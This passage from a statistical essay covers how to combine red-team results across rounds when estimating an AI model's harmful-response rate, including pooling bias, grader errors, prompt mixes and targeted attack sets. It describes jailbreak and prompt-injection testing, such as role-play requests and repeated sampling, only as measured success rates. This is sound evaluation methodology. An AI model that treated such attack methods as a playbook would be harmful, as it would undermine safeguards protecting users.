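Separate posteriors can distort the estimate when there are few runs per prompt, because each one includes its own pseudo-counts. Suppose a model refuses all 100 prompts twice. Each posterior then has a mean harmful-response rate of 0.5/3, or 16.7%, and so does the average over the list. Averaging 100 posteriors shrinks the standard deviation to 1.9 points, so the analyst would confidently estimate a rate of about 17% from 200 refusals and no failures. Fifty refusals per prompt would lower the estimate to 1%. The analyst therefore needs many runs per prompt, or a prior for the prompts that favors low rates.

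Kher and colleagues list the assumption of fixed, independent prompts as a limitation. Their intervals account for randomness in the model's responses but not for the choice of prompts, and their method does not use similarities between prompts.

### Grouping prompts by meaning

Two differently worded prompts can test the same weakness. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of similar prompts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They measured clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for tight clusters. All 15 prompt sets they examined scored above 0.6, and one set of hidden-instruction attacks scored 0.88.

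The model groups prompts with similar embeddings and gives each group a single success rate with a uniform prior. Because the number of groups is unknown, the model tries many values and gives more weight to groupings that fit the results better. The overall rate is the unweighted average of the group rates, so twenty near-copies of one attack count only once.

They tested this on four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts, running every prompt 25 times against two small open models. They then predicted results for prompts held out of the fit. The mean absolute error was 4% to 73% lower than with methods that ignored the grouping. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

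The largest improvement came from an attack that asks for control codes that can disrupt a computer terminal. For one model, the estimated success rate fell from 31% to 26%, and the reported interval narrowed from 22%–40% to 24%–28%. The interval is narrower even with fewer independent samples because the average covers only the groups already on the list, which leaves out the uncertainty about attacks nobody wrote. The result also depends on how the prompts are grouped. When people grouped them by hand, the estimate was 20%, well below that interval.

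The grouping still keeps duplicates from dominating the average, but a developer who wants the population rate also has to model how much the groups differ.

### Overdispersion

Counts are overdispersed when they vary more than the binomial or multinomial distribution predicts. If every influence-operations scenario had a harmful-response rate of 10%, 35% of ten-conversation batches would contain no harmful conversations, and fewer than one in two million would contain eight or more. In a suite whose scenarios have different rates, both kinds of batch are much more common.

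The Dirichlet-multinomial distribution can describe differences between prompts if the analyst uses it as the likelihood in place of the multinomial. Each prompt gets its own outcome probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet with parameters κμ₁, κμ₂ and κμ₃. The μ's are the average probabilities across the population of prompts and sum to 1. The larger the concentration κ, the closer individual prompts are to that average. Each prompt's counts follow the same formula used to predict the next batch, with these parameters in place of the posterior ones. The Dirichlet now represents real differences between prompts rather than uncertainty about one shared set of probabilities.

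The variance of a prompt's count is the multinomial variance times (m + κ)/(1 + κ). This factor equals the design effect with ρ = 1/(1 + κ), so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to κ = 1. With κ = 1 and an average harmful-response rate of 10%, a batch of ten responses has no harmful responses 74% of the time and eight or more 4% of the time. Two scenarios in which almost every response is harmful are therefore unsurprising, and their sixteen or more harmful responses no longer count as separate pieces of evidence about the average.

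The analyst multiplies the probabilities for all the prompts and estimates the μ's and κ together. The estimated κ is large when prompts behave alike, which brings the model close to the ordinary multinomial, and small when they differ sharply, which widens the interval. The analyst can no longer get the posterior by adding counts and must compute it numerically. A single κ also makes partly and fully harmful responses cluster equally strongly in the model, which may be wrong.

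Repeated evaluations of language models show this extra variation. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek fitted the two-outcome version, the beta-binomial, to a mathematics competition and a benchmark of tool use, and it fitted much better than the binomial. The rankings of the AI agents barely changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI tools can find known security flaws. There too, the beta-binomial version of the preferred model predicted better than the binomial one, by 155 units of log predictive density with a standard error of 21.

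Dividing by the design effect is simpler and usually adequate for a rough interval, but it can mislead in close cases. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, an interval widened by the design effect included zero difference, while one from resampling whole facts did not. The paper relies on the resampled interval because resampling uses the statistic in question directly.

### Correcting a count before reusing it

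Suppose the earlier round in the running example consisted of 40 prompts with ten runs each, and ρ was 0.5. The design effect is then 5.5, and dividing by it reduces the counts of 388 refusals, 8 partly harmful responses and 4 fully harmful ones to 70.5, 1.5 and 0.7. The observed harmful-response rate is still 3%, but the round counts as only about 73 independent tests. With the starting prior of one half per outcome, the posterior standard deviation rises from 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points. The analyst should divide the counts before adding the prior, because the prior's pseudo-counts do not come from repeated runs.

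If the new round's 40 tests each used a different prompt, the raw counts would give the earlier round ten times the new round's weight, and the corrected counts would give it less than twice the weight. If the new round instead reused the earlier 40 prompts, its responses would belong to the same groups. Assuming the model had not changed, each group would then have 11 responses, and the effective total would rise only from 72.7 to 73.3. The 40 new tests would together add less information about the wider population than a single independent test.

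This correction accounts only for repetition, so an analyst who doubts that the old results still apply has to reduce their weight further. The correction has to be made before the old results are converted to pseudo-counts. Otherwise, the update treats the 400 raw tests as 400 independent observations, and every later estimate is overconfident.

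## Adding earlier counts at full weight

Suppose the 400 earlier tests in the running example each used a different prompt, so their counts need no correction for repetition. The simplest way to use these counts is full pooling, which adds them to the new counts as if all 440 responses came from a single round.

### The old posterior becomes the new prior

With the starting prior of one half per outcome, the earlier round's posterior is Dir(388.5, 8.5, 4.5). The analyst uses this as the prior for the new round and adds the new counts of 36, 2 and 2, which gives Dir(424.5, 10.5, 6.5). The starting prior is counted only once. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, describe a scale of weights for earlier data, from 0, which ignores the data, to 1, which gives the ordinary Bayesian update.

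| Tests used | Mean harmful-response rate | 95% credible interval | Probability that the rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New round, 40 | 12.0% | 4.1% to 23.4% | 95% |
| Earlier round, 400 | 3.2% | 1.7% to 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Both, 440 | 3.9% | 2.3% to 5.8% | 11% |

The pooled observed rate is 3.6% (10/11 of 3% plus 1/11 of 10%), close to the earlier round's 3% because that round has ten of every eleven tests. A developer who will release the model only if the rate is probably below 5% would release it based on the pooled counts but hold it back based on the new round alone.

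Full pooling also responds slowly to a lasting change. Suppose the true rate rises to 10% and stays there, and every later round of 40 tests has four harmful responses. The pooled rate reaches 5% after four of these rounds and takes 60 rounds to reach 9%.

### Identical rates and similar rates

The update assumes that all 440 responses share one set of outcome probabilities. Statisticians express this assumption through exchangeability. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if its joint probability stays the same under any reordering. The red-team responses are exchangeable if an analyst could shuffle all 440 graded responses and erase the round each came from without losing relevant information.

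Bernardo (1996) explains in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* that an analyst who judges an indefinitely long sequence exchangeable must treat it as a random sample from some model with unknown parameters, and must have a prior for those parameters. This follows from a theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti. With three outcomes, the parameters are the three probabilities of the Dirichlet-multinomial model.

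Bernardo also gives the example of researchers measuring responses to a drug at several doses, in men and women of different ethnic groups. Few people would call the whole sequence exchangeable, but the assumption is often reasonable within one combination of dose, sex and ethnic group. In red-teaming, the corresponding combination is the model, prompt distribution, grader and settings, which together define a harmful-response rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* adds the threat model, which describes the attacker and the harm being tested for.

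The round labels can be informative even when nobody knows which round has the higher rate. Suppose each round's rate is either 3% or 10%, with equal probability and independently of the other round. Two responses from the same round are then both harmful with probability 0.55%, and two responses from different rounds with probability 0.42%. Moving a response from one round to the other changes the joint probability, so the 440 responses are not exchangeable. The two unknown rates are exchangeable, but that is a weaker condition.

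Spiegelhalter, Myles and colleagues (2000), in *Bayesian methods in health technology assessment*, make the same distinction for medical trials that reuse control patients from earlier trials. If the individual patients are exchangeable, the analyst can pool them completely. If only the groups are exchangeable, the analyst needs a hierarchical model, which lets each group have its own rate and pools the groups only partly. "Identical" red-team rounds meet the first condition, and "similar" rounds meet the second. The literature uses "exchangeable" for both conditions, so describing old and new data that way doesn't by itself justify full pooling.

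The difference matters even when the rates have no tendency to rise or fall. In *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues (2026) simulated animal experiments that compare treated groups with a control group. They drew the old and new control rates from the same distribution, so the rates were similar but usually not identical. Methods that pooled the old and new controls always exceeded their intended false alarm rate of 5%, and the excess depended almost entirely on how much the rates varied between studies.

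### How much drift pooling can tolerate

Write p for the true harmful-response rate in the new round and p + d for the true rate in the earlier one, so that d is the drift. With n new tests and N old ones, the expected value of the pooled rate is

( np + N(p + d) ) / (n + N) = p + Nd / (n + N).

The bias is therefore Nd/(n + N). With 40 new tests and 400 old ones, pooling turns 91% of the drift into error.

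In exchange, the pooled rate has less random variation. If a single response has about the same variance in both rounds, v = p(1 − p), the variance of the observed rate falls from v/n to v/(n + N). The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so pooling lowers it when

( Nd / (n + N) )² + v/(n + N) < v/n.

Subtracting v/(n + N) from both sides leaves vN/(n(n + N)) on the right. Multiplying by (n + N)²/N² then gives

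d² < v (1/n + 1/N).

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two observed rates. Pooling therefore improves the average error only if the drift is smaller than one standard error of that difference. For a true rate of 5%, with 40 new tests and 400 old ones, the limit is about 3.6 percentage points. A larger old round hardly changes this limit, because 1/n is already much larger than 1/N. With 400 new tests, the limit falls to 1.5 points, because the new round alone then gives a good estimate.

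### A better estimate with a worse interval

Suppose the true rate was 3% in the earlier round and is 5% in the new one, a drift of two points that is well within the limit. The observed rate from the new round alone has a root mean squared error of 3.4 points. The pooled rate has a bias of −1.8 points and a standard deviation of 0.8, which combine to a root mean squared error of 2.0, so pooling brings the estimate much closer to the truth on average.

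Adding the earlier counts at full weight makes the credible interval less likely to contain the true rate. With the usual starting prior, the 95% interval contains the true rate of 5% only if the two rounds together have at least 14 harmful responses. The expected number is also 14 (2 from the new round and 12 from the old), so the interval contains the true rate only 54% of the time. In almost all the other cases, the whole interval is below the true rate, and the developer would conclude that the model is safer than it is.

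Bias affects average error and coverage differently. The average error includes both bias and random variation, and a 1.8-point bias adds less error than pooling removes by reducing random variation. The interval's width reflects only the remaining random variation. The pooled rate has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the interval extends less than two points to either side of an estimate that is typically 1.8 points too low.

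Adding more earlier tests makes this worse. In the table, the 40 new tests and the two true rates stay the same, and only the number of earlier tests changes.

| Earlier tests | Bias | Root mean squared error | Coverage of the 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.4 points | 95% |
| 40 | −1.0 points | 2.4 points | 95% |
| 400 | −1.8 points | 2.0 points | 54% |
| 1,000 | −1.9 points | 2.0 points | 12% |
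| 4,000 | −2.0 points | 2.0 points | about 0% |

As the old round grows, the bias approaches the full drift of two points while the interval keeps shrinking, so the analyst reports a very precise estimate of the old rate as an estimate of the new one. Menssen and colleagues also note that the pooled variance goes to zero as the old data accumulate, however few new observations there are.

With only 40 earlier tests, the new round still has half the weight, and the interval is wide enough to include the true rate despite the bias. Full pooling is therefore most dangerous when a developer has a large archive and a small new round, which is also when it is most tempting.

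Medical statisticians have measured the same trade-off. In the simulations in *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes*, pooling the old and new studies raised statistical power by 11.2% when the studies did not differ. When they differed, the false-positive rate for a treatment with no effect was between 7.2% and 42.2%, instead of the intended 5%.

Menssen and colleagues also reanalyzed 18 real studies of thyroid cancer in rats, each time using the control groups of the other 17 studies as the old data. In one study, the control group and the lowest-dose group each had tumors in 4 of 50 animals. After pooling, the estimated risk in the lowest-dose group was 3.25 times the risk in the control group, with a lower confidence limit of 1.07, which made the increase statistically significant. This happened because the old control groups had tumor rates of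 only 2% to 3%, which pulled down the estimate for the new control group.

If a developer testing a new safeguard pools old results into the baseline but has only new results for the safeguarded model, a difference between the old and new test rounds will look like an effect of the safeguard.

### Why 40 tests rarely expose a conflict

An analyst can check whether the new counts are surprising given the old ones. Statisticians call a serious mismatch a prior-data conflict. Evans, Guttman and Li (2017) describe a check for Dirichlet priors in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*. The analyst uses the prior to calculate the probability of every possible set of new counts, then adds up the probabilities of all the sets that are no more likely than the observed one. A small total means the new counts are surprising under the prior.

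In the running example, the earlier round's posterior for the harmful-response rate is Beta(13, 388.5). The Dirichlet-multinomial formula with two outcomes gives these probabilities for the next 40 tests:

| Harmful responses in 40 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.5% |
| 1 | 34.7% |
| 2 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 9.9% |
| 4 or more | 4.8% |

Four harmful responses are less likely than any smaller number, so the total for the check is 4.8%. Keeping the partly and fully harmful grades separate lowers it to 4.1%. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two observed proportions, also gives 4.8%. The observed rate has more than tripled, from 3% to 10%, but the evidence of a change is only borderline.

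The check often misses changes large enough to matter. At the usual 5% threshold, it signals a conflict only when at least four of the 40 tests produce harmful responses. If the true rate had risen from 3% to 5%, as in the coverage example, the check would signal a conflict 14% of the time. If the rate had risen to 10%, it would do so 58% of the time. The check cannot detect an improvement, because even zero harmful responses in 40 tests has a probability of 28.5% under the old posterior, which is above the threshold.

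This weakness follows from the condition for pooling. Pooling stops helping when the drift reaches one standard error of the difference between the observed rates, and a two-sided 5% test detects a drift of that size only about 17% of the time. At twice that drift, pooling clearly does harm, but the test still misses the drift about half the time. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of trials that borrow control patients from outside sources, likewise warns that a small current sample may lack the power to detect bias and so lead to inappropriate pooling.

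The choice of approximation can also affect whether a check finds conflict between the prior and the data. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents software that checks priors for clinical trials, and one of its examples also has 40 observations. The software approximates both the prior and the data by normal distributions. Applied to the running example, its formula gives a p-value of 0.16, which is no sign of conflict. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate of 10%, which gives 4.7 percentage points. With a true rate near 3%, the standard error would be 2.8 points. The textbook margin of error fails at zero for the same reason. With rare outcomes, an analyst should use the exact calculation.

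Penn adds that such checks typically have too little power for a yes-or-no decision, and recommends treating the result as a continuous measure of surprise. This suits red-teaming, where a total of 4.8% is a reason to investigate what changed between the rounds, while a total of 50% would be little evidence about whether anything had changed.

### When full weight is right

The counts alone can't show whether full pooling is justified, so the case for it has to rest on how the testers collected them. That case is strongest when a developer extends a test. Suppose the testers draw 440 prompts at random from one source, run 400 of them, and run the other 40 a week later on the same model version, with the same grader and settings. This is one test run in two rounds, so the 440 responses are exchangeable.

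*Using historical data to facilitate clinical prevention trials in Alzheimer disease* likewise permits pooling only if the old and new control groups are exactly equivalent. This may be true of drug trials with basically the same protocol and equivalent patient populations, but it is rarely true otherwise.

When the standard is met, ignoring the old counts is a mistake. Pooling reduces the standard deviation of the harmful-response rate from 5.0 percentage points to 0.9, and the interval keeps its stated meaning. The last 40 tests, with four harmful responses, are then an unlucky batch, and the pooled estimate of 3.9% is better than that batch's estimate of 12.0%.

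Unlucky batches are common when a developer tests many categories. Anthropic would have to compare an old round with a new one for each of its 112 combinations of harm category and language. If each combination had the running example's earlier counts and nothing had changed, about five would show four or more harmful responses in 40 tests by chance. A developer who discarded the old results in just those five would overestimate their rates.

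Even an extended test can fail the standard if the testers choose the later prompts differently. Suppose they study the 12 successful attacks from the first 400 tests and write the last 40 prompts to imitate them. The model, grader and settings are the same, but the rate is higher because the testers chose harder prompts. Adding the two sets of counts would give the rate for a mixture of ordinary and targeted prompts, in proportions that depend only on the testing schedule.

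## When the prompts, the grader or the settings change between rounds

A harmful-response rate can change between rounds while the model stays the same. Harder prompts raise it, and so does a grader that flags more responses. If the test has changed, the earlier counts estimate a different rate from the new ones, and combining them may not give an estimate of anything the developer wants to know.

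### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. The rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which testers obtained a harmful response. The underlying probability depends on the criteria for success, the distribution of goals behind the requests and the conditions of the test. The paper considers a comparison of two rates meaningful if their underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately.

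One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. For the new method, the testers generated 392 responses to each request and graded the most promising one. For the old method, they generated a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The two figures therefore measure different things, so the gap between them does not show which method works better.

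Repetition alone can produce a high rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests from another published study to the open model Llama 2 7B Chat and generated 50 responses to each. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% for the same model and requests with one response each, but it used a different grader and different sampling settings. In a separate experiment with 100 other requests, changing the sampling settings left the single-response rate near 20% in most cases but greatly changed the share of requests that got at least one harmful response in 49 tries.

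If a round recorded only whether any of 50 attempts succeeded, an analyst can't combine its results with those from a round of single responses unless the developer kept the outcome of each attempt.

Counts from two rounds should be added only if the rates are equal or nearly so, but rates can be compared even when they differ. A developer who runs two models through the same test and finds rates of 3% and 10% can compare the models but shouldn't add their counts. Using the same test is therefore necessary for pooling but not sufficient, because the model may have changed too.

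### The mix of prompts

Suppose a model responds harmfully to 1% of direct requests and 12% of role-play requests, which place the same request in a fictional scene. If 80% of the prompts are direct, the overall harmful-response rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.2%. If only 40% are direct, the rate rises to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 12% = 7.6%, even though the model hasn't changed.

An analyst can correct for this if the developer kept separate counts for each type of prompt. Suppose the earlier round in the running example had the 80/20 mix and the new round had the 40/60 mix, with the harmful responses divided as in the table. The analyst computes a separate posterior for each type, starting from the usual pseudo-count of one half per outcome.

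| Prompt type | Harmful, earlier round | Harmful, new round | Posterior from both rounds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 of 320 | 0 of 16 | Beta(4, 333.5) | 1.2% |
| Role-play | 9 of 80 | 4 of 24 | Beta(14, 91.5) | 13.3% |

The analyst then chooses a target mix and averages the rates with those shares. For a mix of 80% direct and 20% role-play, the estimate is 3.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. For the 40/60 mix, it is 8.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. (Repeated draws from the two beta distributions give a credible interval.)

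Full pooling gave 3.9% for the same data. That is roughly the rate for a mix of 76% direct and 24% role-play requests, the proportions the two rounds happen to have when combined.

Separating the request types also makes the new round's result less surprising. Under the pooled posterior from the earlier round, the probability of four or more harmful responses in 40 tests was 4.8%. With a separate posterior for each type and the new round's actual mix of types, it is 39%. Most of the apparent conflict between the rounds came from the larger share of role-play requests in the new round.

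After this correction, adding the old counts to the new round still reduces the standard deviation of the estimate for the 40/60 mix from 5.1 points to 2.0. But the gain depends on each type's rate having stayed the same, which is a weaker assumption than an unchanged overall rate.

The developer has to choose the target mix, because the statistical method doesn't determine it. They might base it on a sample of real traffic or on a judgment about which requests a determined attacker would send, and the two can give very different estimates. The estimate should be published with the mix it uses.

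### Weighting individual responses

Importance weights do the same repair one response at a time, which helps when prompts differ in many ways at once. Each old response gets a weight equal to its prompt type's share in the target mix divided by its share in the old round. To move the earlier round from 80/20 to 40/60, direct responses get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and role-play responses get 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted harmful-response rate is

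(0.5 × 3 + 3 × 9) / (0.5 × 320 + 3 × 80) = 28.5/400 = 7.1%,

compared with the raw 3%.

The weights still add up to 400, but the round no longer carries the information of 400 tests, because 60% of the estimate now rests on 80 responses. A common formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 400² / (320 × 0.25 + 80 × 9) = 200.

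Even 200 is too high here, because role-play responses carry the large weights and also vary the most, which the formula doesn't account for. Calculating the variance for each type separately gives the equivalent of about 146 independent tests. An analyst who enters the weighted counts as pseudo-counts should first scale them down to that total, which leaves about 10.4 harmful responses and 135.4 refusals. Entering the unscaled 28.5 would count more than twice as many harmful responses as the testers saw in the earlier round.

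The effective sample size falls quickly as the old and target prompt mixes diverge. If only 8 of the 400 earlier prompts had been role-play, each of those 8 would need a weight of 30, and the formula would give an effective sample size of 22.

The old counts contain no results for a new prompt type, so its share of the old round is zero and calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose a new type makes up a fifth of the target mix and the other four fifths have an estimated rate of 8.4%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 6.7% to 26.7%, depending on the new type's rate, and only new tests can narrow that range. Spreading the weight over the old types would hide this uncertainty by assuming that the new type's rate equals their average.

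Reweighting also corrects only for differences that the labels capture. If the testers rewrite the role-play prompts to be more persuasive, the label and the shares can stay the same while the rate rises. The prompts may not even belong in the category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a published set against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. If a developer removed the harmless questions from such a set between rounds, the rate would fall because answers to them would no longer be counted as harmful responses.

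### Errors by the grader

Let θ now be the true harmful-response rate, as careful experts applying the intended criteria would judge it. A grader's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful response, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a harmless one. The expected observed rate is

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term is the harmful responses the grader catches, and the second is the harmless ones it flags by mistake. When harmful responses are rare, the second term can easily be larger. With θ at 1%, sensitivity at 95% and specificity at 98%, the observed rate is 0.95% + 1.98% = 2.9%, so about two thirds of the flagged responses are harmless. Raising the specificity to 99% cuts the observed rate to 1.9%, so this small improvement in the grader would make the model appear a third safer.

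These errors distort a comparison between two rates less than they distort a pooled rate. Suppose the same grader, with a specificity of 98%, scores two models with true rates of 1% and 3%. The observed rates are 2.9% and 4.8%, so the order is right and the difference is nearly right. But both rates are too high, and so is any rate pooled from them.

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction:

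θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This correction works well only if the analyst knows the specificity precisely. If the specificity is 98% but the analyst uses 97.5%, an observed rate of 2.9% is corrected to about 0.5% instead of 1%. If the analyst uses 97%, the corrected rate is negative. Estimating a specificity near 98% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 harmless responses checked by people, far more than most red-team categories contain.

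The Bayesian version puts the grader's errors into the likelihood. The probability that a response is flagged is then the observed rate instead of θ, and each round can have its own sensitivity and specificity. For example, if the grader's specificity was 98% in the earlier round and 99% in the new one, with a sensitivity of 95% in both, and the rounds share one true rate, then the best estimate of that rate from 12 flags in 400 responses in the earlier round and 4 in 40 in the new one is about 2.1%. Adding the raw counts gives 3.6%. The posterior is no longer a beta distribution, so the analyst can't update it by simply adding counts, but can compute it numerically on a grid of rates. With three grades, a table of nine probabilities replaces sensitivity and specificity, one for each pairing of a true grade with an assigned one.

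A grader's errors depend partly on the model that wrote the responses, so they can change between rounds even when the grader stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, scored by a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The expected observed rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the grader wrongly flags more of the first system's responses. They also cite a real case: Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their graders often mistook a safe behavior specific to Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made such mistakes on other models. A developer who pools rounds therefore needs a sample of human-checked responses from each model version.

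The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes estimating the grader's effect in the same regression as the main result. The regression predicts each score from a weighted sum of factors, which can include whether a person or a language model did the grading, and its Bayesian form gives a distribution for each weight. The design needs some overlap, such as a set of responses that both graders have scored. If each grader scored only one round, no regression can separate the grader's effect from a change in the model.

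A change in the rubric can matter more than any error rate. For its new influence-operations suite, Anthropic counts partial assistance toward a harmful outcome as harmful, even when the model doesn't complete the request. In the running example, 4 of the 400 responses in the earlier round were fully harmful and 8 were partly harmful, so the rate is 1% if only the fully harmful ones count and 3% if both do. A developer who stored all three grades can calculate the rate under either rule, but one who stored only "pass" or "fail" cannot.

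### Prompts chosen because they worked

Red teams naturally keep the prompts that succeeded. These prompts make a demanding test, but the results from the model they succeeded against can't be treated as an ordinary round, because the prompts were selected using those results.

Suppose testers have 1,000 prompts. The old model responds harmfully 2% of the time to 900 of them and 60% of the time to the other 100, for an average of 7.8%. The testers send each prompt once and keep those that get a harmful response, which will be about 18 of the first kind and 60 of the second. The old model's recorded rate on these 78 prompts is 100%, because the testers dropped all the others. If they ran the 78 again on the same model, the rate would be about 47%, because some of the first successes were luck.

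Now suppose a newer model has the same average rate on the 1,000 candidates, but its weaknesses are unrelated to the old model's. Its expected rate on the 78 prompts is 7.8%. It looks far safer than the old model even in the fair rerun, because the testers chose prompts that fit the old model's weaknesses. In practice, models from one developer share many weaknesses, so the gap would be smaller. Using the old counts as pseudo-counts would still make the new model's estimated rate on these prompts too high.

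Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark has this problem because its attacks come from public competitions against particular models. Models that were targets in a competition typically do worse on the benchmark, since participants often tailored attacks to them. In July, Anthropic kept one targeted model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its chart with a warning that its results were not directly comparable. Anthropic now reports results only for models that were not targets. In September it dropped some older models for this reason, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Excluding targeted models is the right response, because rerunning the attacks on them would correct for lucky successes in the competition but not for the tailoring.

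Even with the targets excluded, the attacks aren't a random sample, because Gray Swan selected ones that worked across several models. The success rate on the benchmark is therefore probably higher than the rate for all the attacks that participants submitted.

Developers also retire tests that have become too easy. Anthropic stopped using an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. This makes sense when a test is meant to tell models apart, but archived rounds then tend to be easier than current ones. Pseudo-counts from a retired benchmark would therefore pull the estimate for its successor toward zero. The direction of the bias depends on why the testers changed the prompts, which can't be inferred from the counts alone.

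### The same models in two system cards

Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 and September card for Fable 5.1 include results for several models in common. Each row of the table compares results for the same model, so any difference must come from the test, the settings or chance.

| Test and model | July | September | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious computer-use tasks not refused, Opus 5 | 6.25% | 6.25% | None: same 112 tasks |
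| Malicious coding requests not refused, Opus 5 | 11.0% | 16.4% | Evaluation updates |
| Harmful single prompts on claude.ai, Fable 5 | 1.49% | 0.46% | Routine evaluation updates |
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts, Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | More attacks, fallback model included |
| Automated coding attacks "without thinking", Opus 5 | 0.41% | 3.61% | Thinking setting corrected, fallback model included |
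| Automated coding attacks "without thinking", Sonnet 5 | 0.29% | 0.15% | Thinking setting corrected |

In the coding row, Opus 5's failure rate rose by half. With 61 prompts run ten times each, the rise is about 2.8 standard errors if we treat every run as independent, and more if the prompts stayed the same. Mythos 5's failure rate on the same test fell from 9.75% to 9.3%. A developer therefore couldn't convert old coding results to the new test by multiplying every model's rate by the same factor.

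Fable 5's harmful-response rate on claude.ai fell by more than two thirds, while its rate on the API stayed at 3.06% and Opus 5's rate on claude.ai stayed at 1.46%. If new prompts or a new grader had applied to every model, the other rates would probably have changed too. A change to the settings for Fable 5 on claude.ai would explain the pattern better, but Anthropic attributes such differences only to routine evaluation updates. An analyst who had only the published rates could not choose a correction.

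The last two rows involve a mislabeled setting. Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which Anthropic calls thinking. Gray Swan discovered that its earlier runs labeled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking, because a change in the API's defaults had switched it on. The earlier counts were accurate, but they measured the models with thinking on. After the correction, Sonnet 5's count fell from about 23 successful attacks in 8,000 attempts to 12. That difference is small enough to be chance, because the successes came from only a few scenarios.

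The much larger change for Opus 5 probably has a different cause. The September results were the first to include responses from Opus 4.8, the fallback for blocked requests. In this test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. Attackers succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 overall, but in none of the 369 requests that it answered itself. The overall rate is the correct one for users of the product, who get whichever model answers. But if the same results were reused as pseudo-counts for the next Fable model, almost all of them would be responses from Opus 4.8.

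### Rerunning and regrading

The cleanest remedy is to run the old model on the new test. Anthropic did this with an automated test of its safeguards against cyber misuse. It removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded one grader to a newer model and set the number of runs at eight per model. It then reran the test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 alongside Fable 5.1. All four were tested with the same tasks, graders and settings, so differences in their results reflect the models, their safeguards and chance.

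With a rerun, a developer can also separately estimate the effect of the test, by comparing the old model's results on the old and new tests, and the effect of the model, by comparing the old and new models on the new test. In the running example, the developer could send the new round's 40 prompts to the old model. If the old model also gave four harmful responses, the higher rate would probably be due to the prompts or the grader. If it gave only one, the new model would look worse, but Fisher's exact test comparing 4 in 40 with 1 in 40 gives a p-value of 0.36, so the developer would need a larger rerun to be sure.

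However, rerunning tests on the old model to get pseudo-counts is often a poor use of money. A developer who can afford 400 more automated tests could run them on the new model and estimate its rate directly, with no assumption about the old one. Reruns are worth the cost when the developer wants to know how much the model changed or to put a long series of old results on the current scale. They are possible only if the old model is still available with its original system prompt and safeguards.

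If only the grader or the rubric has changed, the developer can regrade the stored responses, which is cheaper than collecting new ones. This is especially useful when people wrote the attacks by hand, since their time was the main expense and the developer doesn't have to pay for it again.

Stored answers can be regraded when the answer key changes, but a changed prompt requires new answers. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, asking each model every question once without the relevant rule and once with its text supplied. When one answer key turned out to be out of date, Epstein rescored the stored answers given without the rule but left the results with the supplied rule unmeasured. He had earlier changed the format of nine questions and rerun every model on them.

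Epstein also states that a benchmark score can be compared with others from the same version, or from a later version that only added models. He reached three models through a different service, with different prompting and sampling settings, and reports their results in a separate block. A red-team archive should likewise record the versions of the prompt set, grader and settings used for each count, so that an analyst can see which counts are comparable.

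The developer must regrade the refusals as well as the flagged responses. A stricter grader may find harm in responses that the old one passed, and regrading only the 12 flagged responses in the earlier round could lower the count but never raise it. If regrading all 388 refusals is too expensive, the developer can regrade a random sample. Suppose the new grader confirms the 12 and flags 2 of 100 sampled refusals. Scaling up gives about 8 more harmful responses among the 388, for a total of about 20 and a rate of 4.9%. The Wilson interval for 2 in 100 runs from 0.6% to 7.0%, so the number of additional harmful responses could be from 2 to 27. The analyst has to include that uncertainty in the prior, because entering 20 as an ordinary count would treat the estimated 8 as graded responses.

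## How far harmful-response rates move between model versions

A harmful-response rate can change between model versions even if the prompts, grader and settings stay fixed. Several research groups have measured this by giving successive versions of a model the same test. In three of these tests, moving to the next version typically multiplied or divided the odds of a bad response by about 1.7 to 2. (The odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate, so a rate of 20% has odds of 0.25.) A few models changed much more, and the rates for some harm categories moved in opposite directions.

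### Large changes on fixed tests

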